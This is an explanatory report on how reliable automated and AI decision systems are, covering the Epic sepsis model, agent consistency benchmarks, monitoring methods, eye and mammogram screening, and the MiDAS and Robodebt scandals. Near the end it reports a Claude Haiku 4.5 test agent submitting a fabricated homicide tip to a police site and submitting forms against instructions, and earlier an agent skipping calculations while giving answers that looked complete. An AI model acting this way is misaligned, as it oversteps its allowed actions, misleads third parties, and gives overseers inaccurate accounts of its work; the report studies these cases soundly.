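The laboratory results therefore probably understate the benefit of adding a doctor who can examine the patient, and overstate the benefit of adding a clerk who works through a long queue with only the information the system had.

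Trials in ordinary workplaces could check this, but few exist. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model's help and 2.0% of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. So a tool can do well on written cases and still make little measurable difference to patients, most of whom get better anyway. The trial had no group treated by the model alone, which would have been hard to justify.

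An organisation can partly answer this question without taking that risk by recording what the system would have decided in each case before the reviewer sees it, then comparing both decisions with the outcome. This works well for a diagnosis that a later test confirms. It works less well for bail or hiring because of the selective-labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the people who were released or hired.

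## Whether reliability shown in tests lasts in use

An organisation that removes its human reviewer because a system handled past cases well is relying on the system to handle future cases about as well. It will also have fewer people checking the system's decisions.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Distribution shift can make a system less accurate even though nobody has changed it. Suppose the warehouse agent learned to forecast demand from sales to repair shops, which buy a few dozen brake cables at a time. If the warehouse wins a contract with a bicycle factory that buys 5,000 cables twice a year, the agent's past accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will forecast the factory's orders.

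The organisation may not notice the decline if it learns outcomes late or never. A bank can wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The selective-labels problem makes it hard both to test a system before use and to tell when it has got worse.

People also adapt to a system. If suppliers work out that the warehouse agent always picks the cheapest quote that promises delivery within seven days, slower suppliers will start promising seven days. The promise is then a much weaker guide to when the cables will arrive.

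An agent's reliability can also change when its software is updated. The supplier may replace the language model with a new version, and changes to the harness, the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools, can matter just as much. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with a proprietary harness, but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. A business that builds its own harness can't count on getting either score.

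### A sepsis warning that did worse in hospital

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and quick treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports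 that Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

Distribution shift may explain only part of the gap, because Epic and the hospital were measuring different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. The Michigan researchers also left out scores that came after a doctor had started treatment, when a warning is of little use. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a patient's score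 could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in the outside tests, and the lowest score was slightly worse than guessing.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had already tuned it.

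| | Epic's AUC | Hospitals' AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in Michigan, 0.47–0.83 across outside tests |
| Second version | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems |

This time the developer's figures proved accurate, and the new version beat the old one at all four health systems. But the AUC does not show how much the alarm setting had to vary between them. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases. Even with a setting chosen for each health system, only 13% to 26% of the visits that triggered an alarm involved sepsis.

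The test also left out people who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The AUC of 0.82 there excludes them, and a hospital has to find them some other way.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first. A better update had existed for about three years, so a published warning and a replacement weren't enough to end use of the old model.

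### The same task, eight times in a row

An agent can also give different results on the same task when the cases, the people and the software stay the same. Researchers measure this with pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs. If the runs are independent, an agent that solves a task 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of solving it in all of eight runs (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430).

That calculation works for a single task but can be wrong when 90% is an average over many tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their runs on 100 tasks. The first has a 90% chance on every task, so it would solve about 43 tasks eight times in a row. The second always solves 90 tasks and always fails the other 10, so it would solve those 90 eight times in a row. The second agent is much easier to leave unattended, because its owner can learn which 10 tasks not to give it.

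Real agents fall somewhere between having the same chance of success on every task and always passing some tasks while always failing the rest. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a study by Mehta in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. The rate would have fallen below 2% if the agent had a 60% chance on every task, and would have stayed at 60% if it always passed the same tasks.

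*Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a similar pattern on 80 questions that a business analyst might get, such as working out a total from a folder of government spreadsheets. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded in 64% of runs, but Opus 5 solved 54% of the questions in all five of its runs, while Gemini solved 41%. If each model had had a 64% chance on every question, both would have solved about 11% of the questions in all five runs (0.64⁵ ≈ 0.107). The two models tie on average success, but Opus 5 is the safer one to use without supervision.

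Five runs are also too few to give a good estimate of an agent's reliability on any one task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run will succeed on all five 59% of the time, and so look perfectly consistent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) works out how uncertain reliability estimates are, for one task and for an average over many.

### Fifty steps, and what recovery changes

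If errors at each step are independent, the success rates multiply, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only about 60% of 50-step tasks. The completion rate rises quickly if the agent detects and corrects some of its errors.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Chance that no error remains after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 60.5% |
| Half | 78% |
| Four fifths | 90% |

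In tests, agents have succeeded both more and less often than the simple calculation predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chores in simulated business software, such as replacing an expired password and then fetching a reading. The models completed 93% of the separate chores. They completed 74% of chains of 20 chores, excluding some chains that no model ever completed, and 61% with those included. Chains succeeded 33 percentage points more often than multiplying the success rates of their chores would predict.

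Recovery is probably one reason. Another is that later chores in a chain depended on earlier ones only in places, and a typical successful run needed just 14 calls to the software. In 77% of failed runs, the agent did all the work correctly and erred only in delivering the final answer. In the warehouse, that would mean sending the right purchase order and then giving the buyer the wrong order number.

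By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. Some of the later steps may have been wrong only because they built on an earlier mistake, so the agents were not necessarily getting worse at individual steps.

The kind of error may explain the difference. Every obstacle in Wan and colleagues' tests came with documentation or an accurate error message that showed how to get past it, whereas a wrong assumption produces no error message. Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed runs by ten leading models and found that in 57% of the runs the model had settled on a wrong interpretation early and stuck to it. For example, an agent that misreads "32" as the stock count can carry out every later step correctly and still place a bad order.

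### How consistent the newest agents are

The best score on the analyst questions rose from 54% to 62.5% in the four months to December 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 50 of the 80 questions in all five runs. An analyst who gives it the other 30 still has to check the answers.

The evidence is mixed on whether consistency improves automatically as models get stronger. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models from before autumn 2026, found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found that a stronger model made agents more consistent at finding the causes of computer faults. For about a third of the cases, agents using the weaker model, Luna, succeeded in some runs but not in others.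 With the stronger model, Sol, that share fell to 7% or 8%. The share of cases solved at least once hardly rose, so the improvement came mostly from reliably solving cases that Luna had solved only some of the time.

Measurements of an agent's consistency can vary considerably from one test to another. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using the model Sonnet gave varying results on 46% of 50 tasks. In a separate set of runs with the same settings, on the 87 tasks from which those 50 came, it gave varying results on 25%. Of 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. A company that tested the agent once on each task could easily have concluded that it could do some of the other 12.

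Tests on realistic medical work still show wide gaps. In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 75 tasks with real patient data, such as correcting an X-ray report or finding planted errors in a hospital database. The table shows results for the two strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI and an older one.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
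| Tasks passed, of 75 | 43 (57.3%) | 38 (50.7%) | 24 (32.0%) |

These scores understate the agents' ability a little, because many tasks bundle several questions and an agent has to get all of them right. The averages also cover very different kinds of work. Opus 5.5 passed nine of ten tasks that involved finding tumour tissue on slides, but no agent passed more than three of ten on CT scans or two of ten on MRI. A hospital could reasonably consider Opus 5.5 for finding tumour tissue on slides and rule it out for work on CT and MRI scans.

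An agent's result can look finished even when the agent has skipped some of the work. Opus 5 correctly answered 48 of 51 questions about patient records when it was given them in smaller batches, but only 27 when it was given all 51 at once. In the second case, it left 24 of the calculations undone and filled in whichever answer was most common in the examples. Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both ways. Each agent had only one scored attempt at each task, so the study can't show whether Opus 5.5 would get the same result again.

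### Whether an agent knows when it is likely to be wrong

An inconsistent agent would be less of a problem if it could pick out its own doubtful answers and pass them to a person. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration improved in newer models, but discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, improved only on the customer-service tasks. On general research tasks it did not improve, and some of the most recent models were worse.

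For deferral, discrimination matters more, because the agent has to choose which cases to pass on.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests something simpler, whether a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. It consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In the autumn of 2026 the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which led on the analyst questions.

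Suppose two agents in a deferral system each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and either guess wrong or decline on the other 400.

| | Guesses 59% of the time | Guesses 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 16 |
| Passed to a person | 164 | 384 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 28% | 3% |

The second agent needs more than twice as much of a person's time, but its answers are far safer to act on. A low rate is not enough, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and on that measure Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54 points out of 100. The best score a year earlier was 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports, and Artificial Analysis has since removed some of the easier questions. Models have become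 much better at this but still differ greatly. The test covers remembered facts, and an agent that can look things up may guess less often.

An organisation can run the agent several times and defer when the answers disagree, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's self-reports. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) finds that disagreement is a useful sign of uncertainty when agents choose which software tool to call and with what settings. A filter trained on one model's answers worked almost as well on another's.

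Out of every 100 analyst questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 41 in all five runs, 40 in some of them and 19 in none. A rule that defers whenever the five answers differ would send all 40 of the mixed cases to a person. It would also catch any of the 19 where the wrong answers differed, but not those where the agent made the same mistake five times. In the worst case, 19 of the 60 answers it kept would be wrong. Models often stick to an early misreading, so the rule would probably miss some of the 19. The method also costs five times as much as a single run.

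### Monitoring without reviewing each case

An organisation that doesn't check individual decisions can still watch for signs that the system is getting worse. None of the usual methods catches everything, so it matters which failures each one misses.

#### Checking whether the inputs have changed

A drift check compares current cases with those from testing. Suppose a clinic tested its software when 80% of its photographs came from an old camera and 20% from a new one, and the split is now half and half. A common measure, the population stability index, adds up (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*) for each group, where *a* is the group's share now and *b* its share in testing. Here it comes to 0.42, and many analysts treat anything above 0.25 as a large change.

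The check is fast because it doesn't wait for outcomes. But it doesn't show whether the change does any harm, since the software may handle the new camera well. It also misses cases where the inputs look the same but their meaning has changed. If a supplier's seven-day deliveries start taking twelve days, the stock counts, sales and prices that the warehouse agent reads will look normal while the shelves run empty.

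#### Auditing outcomes later

An outcome audit, in which someone compares the agent's decisions with what happened, would catch the slow supplier. The main difficulty is that good systems make few errors, so an audit has to be large to detect a change. Suppose an agent's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. An auditor who checks 100 decisions a month expects one error at the old rate and two at the new rate. If two or more errors set off an alarm, it will sound in 26% of months at the old rate and fail to sound in 40% of months at the new rate. With 2,000 decisions a month and an alarm at 30 errors, those figures fall to about 2% and 4%.

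Audits also miss whatever has no recorded outcome, and they come too late for the people affected in the meantime. The system can also influence the outcome the auditor uses to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered certain tests and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so appear correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the number of sepsis cases hadn't changed when the new model arrived, which suggests the effect was small. They say the problem has no standard solution.

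#### Asking the same questions every day

A company that rents its model can watch for unannounced changes by giving it a fixed set of questions at regular intervals. *GardenBench* does this by putting the same prompts to the same models at the same time on different days. A sudden drop in scores suggests that the supplier has changed something. Because the test questions never change, this method can't detect a change in the company's customers. It can also miss a decline on other tasks if the model keeps answering the test questions well.

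#### Running two versions side by side

Before switching to a new version, an organisation can run it on live cases while the old version still makes the decisions. Staff then review the cases where the two disagree. This is a good way to catch an update that breaks something, but it misses mistakes that both versions make. It also can't show how people would respond to the new version, because only the staff reviewing the disagreements see its decisions.

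Sometimes an organisation can't test a model by running it silently. The four health systems in the sepsis study ran the old model silently after switching to the new one. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Agents that take several steps are also harder to compare. Suppose the live warehouse agent orders from the usual supplier, but the silent one would have asked the fast supplier for a quote. That quote never arrives, so the silent agent can only continue in a simulation, and the comparison then depends on how realistic the simulated supplier's replies are.

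## What happened where systems decided without a person

The best-documented cases of software deciding without a person include an eye test that detects most cases of the disease it looks for, and a fraud detector that made tens of thousands of findings a state government later reversed. For each case, it helps to ask what the system decided, how it was tested, how often it was wrong, who could contest the result, and how the errors came to light.

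### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the images. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph both eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or finds no more than mild disease, and the patient should be tested again in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis.

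*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the FDA's decision. Before the trial, the team, which included people from the company that makes the system, locked the software and set two minimum requirements. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, had to be above 85%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software clears, had to be above 82.5%.

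Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people. Practice staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. Expert photographers then took better pictures and scans of the same eyes, and a specialist centre graded them. The table covers the 819 people who had a result from both the system and the centre.

| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
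| Software does not refer the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, so the system passed. It detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a sight-threatening form of the disease. In earlier studies, eye doctors who examined patients directly detected 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard, though in different patients.

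An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a set of laboratory images. Researchers measured the drop before the FDA authorised the system, whereas hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the sepsis model when its drop was measured.

The software gave no diagnosis for 33 people whom the specialist centre could grade, and 10 of them had the disease, so withholding an answer was useful as long as somebody sent all 33 to a specialist. The software also did not flag 13 people with signs that can point to macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss, because its developers built it to look for only one group of conditions.

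#### What happened after approval

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 American clinics have used the system, but this number doesn't show how many of the diagnoses were right. The maker also accepts contractual liability for the diagnosis, which partly meets the demand that somebody should answer for a decision.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* found that specialist clinics became more productive with autonomous AI, which supports the argument that such systems can widen access to care. But patients still have to attend their appointments. In one study in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, 99 of 279 people attended a follow-up within three months of AI-assisted screening, compared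 with 14 of 117 without it. About two thirds of the AI-assisted group still didn't attend in that time. The study wasn't randomized, and human graders worked alongside the AI.

Results for one eye-screening product are weak evidence about another. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* tested a different system on patients from 45 sites. The system classified 20.9% of photographs as unreadable for diabetic retinopathy, while expert graders rejected 13.1%. The additional rejections mean extra visits for patients but are fairly safe.

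A third system had the opposite fault and rejected too few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that at a public health centre in India, human graders judged the images of 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, while the software rejected only four. The software detected 78.9% of cases that needed a referral, but only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A clinic that bought this system because of the American trial would be relying on evidence about different software.

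### Removing one reader, or both

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. MASAI, a trial within the national programme, tested whether software could replace one of them for most women. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the software scored the mammograms of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A similar number of women had the usual two readers and no AI.

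The trial's main outcome was the number of women who developed interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. These include cancers that the radiologists missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11, so AusDoc's headline about a 12% cut overstates the result. The trial did show, as intended, that the new arrangement was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

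Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so the extra detection didn't bring more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Dropping the second reading for every woman would have cut it by 50%, so the software must have replaced the second reader for the great majority of women.

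The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of removing the second reader from the effect of helping the first. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the result is good evidence for using one reader with AI, but it doesn't show that screening would be safe without a radiologist.

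#### Chest X-rays that look normal

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines software that reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it finds nothing wrong, and passes every other X-ray to a radiologist. The company Oxipit has European certification for such a product. British hospitals can't use it this way because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign each report. The incentive to change those rules is strong, since an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report.

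Studies have found sensitivity above 99% when researchers set the software to be very cautious, but specificity then fell to between 28% and 67%. How much work this saves depends on how many X-rays are normal. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 522 X-rays that family doctors and outpatient clinics had requested from one English hospital trust. Two radiologists judged 458 (88%) normal.

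At that rate, 1,000 X-rays would include 880 normal and 120 abnormal ones. With 99% sensitivity, the software would wrongly clear about one of the 120. It would correctly clear about 250 of the normal ones at the lower specificity and 590 at the higher. Radiologists would still have to read about 750 X-rays in the first case and 410 in the second.

That one mistake would be hard to find. Hospitals usually discover reporting errors when radiologists disagree about an image, but no radiologist has looked at these. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal. If the software had cleared 591 X-rays and one was wrong, checking 100 of them would have about a one in six chance of finding the mistake.

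A correct X-ray report can also be inadequate. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. The software may have no record of the cough, so the doctor who asked for the X-ray still has to decide what a normal result means for that patient. The figures come from accuracy studies, and the article gives no error rate from hospitals where software already reports alone.

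### Fraud findings from averaged wages

From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided whether people in Michigan had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently, often without any staff involved. Government Technology reports that Michigan's penalties were the highest in the country, and that the state collected them from wages and tax refunds.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure, that 93% of the findings the state had re-examined by then were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts as 20,965 of 22,427 cases. The state then reviewed the rest, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed.

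| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency says that most people whose findings it reversed in this review had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to commit fraud. So MiDAS often detected a real overpayment but wrongly treated it as fraud, a much more serious accusation. Wage records can show that someone received too much, but not what they intended.

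The table also doesn't prove that an investigator halved the error rate, because the state didn't assign cases to investigators at random. But having staff involved did not make the findings dependable. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, May 2017) reports that the agency had by then reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. It reversed 72% of those because it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

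Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Spread over the whole quarter, the $6,500 averages $500 a week, so the person appears to have been earning money in every week of the claim. An investigator who accepts this averaging will reach the same wrong conclusion as the computer, however carefully they check the arithmetic. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

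People could appeal to an administrative law judge, but appeals settled only 4,955 of roughly 67,700 cases. The state later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, so the lack of an appeal was very poor evidence that a finding was correct. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* reports that claimants felt they had virtually no recourse.

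Judges' rulings in the appeals that went ahead, internal records the agency had to release, a federal lawsuit and pressure from a congressman all helped reveal the problem. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, more than a year before the 93% figure came out. The reviews led to more than $20.8 million in refunds.

#### Robodebt

Australia made almost the same mistake on a much larger scale. A welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt, which ran in full from 2016 to 2019, compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax office records. Where the two did not match, the scheme could divide the yearly income by 26 and treat the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 over the summer and nothing while on benefits would seem to have earned A$500 a fortnight all year.

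Staff used to check such mismatches themselves, often by asking the employer. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply, the system could use the average.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the scheme's method of averaging income did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet the following year left out that advice. The commission also heard from families who linked suicides to the debt notices.

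People won individual appeals, but this did not stop the scheme. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings in individual cases but kept using averages for everyone else, and it did not ask a court to settle the question. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case. In 2021, the judge who approved a class-action settlement put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, against about 433,000 people.

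An accuracy rate would not measure everything that was wrong with Robodebt. Some of the people it pursued probably did owe money, but the government had no legal basis for a debt that rested only on averaged income, even if the amount was correct.

### A false tip to the police

A language-model agent can make mistakes outside any task its owner meant to give it. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the agent filled in the form there and submitted it.

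The model wrote the tip as a witness who remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. Anthropic interprets the record as showing that the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. That may be right, but a detective who received the tip could not have known that.

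The agent had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that these instructions did not rule out sending forms. A more explicit rule might not have been enough. In another evaluation, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it still submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page.

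The police site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police had not known about it until then and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic stopped the test that had produced the tip and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

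Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incident with other cases of models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. For the police tip, the minimal impact depended on a spam filter that the company didn't control. The known incidents aren't enough to calculate an error rate, which would also require knowing how many forms the agents sent in total and how many of those somebody checked.

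### What separates the cases

The table puts the cases side by side.

| | Test before use | Errors | Who could contest the result | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening (IDx-DR) | Trial with 900 people | 13% of disease missed, 9% of others referred needlessly | The patient, by seeing an eye doctor | Specialists graded the same eyes |
| Normal chest X-rays | Accuracy studies | Under 1% of abnormal X-rays missed at cautious settings | The referring doctor, in the proposed system | Random checks, in the proposed system |
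| Mammograms (MASAI) | The trial itself | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women | A woman with symptoms, by seeing a doctor | Later diagnoses |
| Unemployment fraud (MiDAS) | None mentioned in the state's reviews | 85% of computer-only findings reversed | The claimant, before a judge | Appeals, a lawsuit, released records |
| Welfare debts (Robodebt) | Legal advice against the method | Debts based only on averages had no legal basis | The recipient, before a tribunal | Tribunal and court cases, a public inquiry |
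| Police tip | None for this action | Unknown | Nobody, as the police didn't know | Anthropic found it after 72 days |

Whether a person was involved is a weak guide to which cases went well. IDx-DR worked without a clinician, while thousands of MiDAS findings were wrong even though an investigator had handled them.

The medical systems answer a narrow question, and somebody can check the answer against a better photograph or a later diagnosis. This also makes it possible to test the systems before putting them into use. Even a small trial can reveal a disastrous error rate. If Michigan had rechecked 50 computer-only findings before sending any out, about 42 would have been wrong, assuming the same error rate as in the final review.

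The systems also handle missing information differently. IDx-DR prompts for another photograph and, if that fails, gives no diagnosis. MiDAS and Robodebt had no record of what a person had earned in a particular week or fortnight, so they used an average as if it were the actual figure. Under deferral, those cases would have gone to someone who could ask the employer for the missing figures. In Michigan, weekly figures were often hard to get even during the review, and the agency reversed the finding when the employer didn't provide them.

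The consequences of a mistake may matter more than how often mistakes occur. In the eye trial, 65 of the 238 people the software referred, or 27%, didn't need to go. The trial had deliberately recruited extra people who were likely to have the disease. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have it, about half of all referrals would be unnecessary at the same sensitivity and specificity. It would be unacceptable for a fraud detector to be wrong that often. But a needless referral leads only to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have regularly anyway, whereas the accusation of fraud led straight to a penalty.

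A missed case of eye disease is more serious, because the patient goes home reassured. The test is repeated every year, so the system may detect the disease later, and the trial suggests that the system rarely misses the forms that need urgent treatment. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, so for many the alternative to the system is no examination.

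Appeals help the people who make them, and can also show an organisation that its method is wrong if somebody looks for a pattern in them. Australia's tribunal gave the government that warning more than two years before the scheme stopped.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Two of the six cases are public scandals, but this doesn't mean that a third of automated systems fail so badly. These cases are well known because researchers published a trial or because a failure became news. Systems that work adequately in a back office rarely get either kind of attention, and neither do systems that fail unnoticed.

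Suppose there are 1,000 automated systems and 50 are seriously flawed. If journalists expose 10 of the flawed ones and researchers publish trials of 10 good ones, half of the documented systems will be seriously flawed, although the true rate is 5%. Documented cases can also understate the rate. If most organisations don't check outcomes, far more than 50 systems could be flawed and the documented cases would look the same.

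The error rates in the table also have different denominators. The 85% for MiDAS is a share of the people it accused, while the 13% for IDx-DR is a share of the people who were ill. Michigan's review didn't look for fraud that MiDAS had missed, so nobody can calculate the system's sensitivity.

The cases also can't show which safeguard matters most. IDx-DR had a narrow task, a prior trial, a way to refuse poor photographs and a mild consequence for false alarms, while MiDAS and Robodebt had none of these. To find out how much each safeguard contributes, researchers would need to compare systems that have some of them and lack others. They would have to list these systems before the outcomes were known, perhaps including newer experiments such as Utah's prescribing pilots, and check every outcome in the same way.

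## How oversight of automated decisions is organised

Lawmakers have had to choose safeguards without that kind of comparison, and their choices differ. A British lender can let software refuse a loan if the applicant can then ask a person to review the decision. An Arizona insurer must have a doctor review a refusal of treatment before issuing it. Utah has doctors check every automated prescription at first and plans to drop most of the checks if the results are good.

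### European rights over automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. Under regulators' guidance, the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a clerk who routinely passes on the computer's answer doesn't count.

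The EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of this right in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender could say a member of staff had made the decision, which would leave a gap in the law.

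The court gave no figure for when a lender draws strongly on a score, but the lender's records would help to settle the question. If staff approve only 2 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score in effect determines the decision, but that is much harder to argue if they approve 40. Wilson and colleagues propose a similar test for humanwashing, which is whether the human has any effect.

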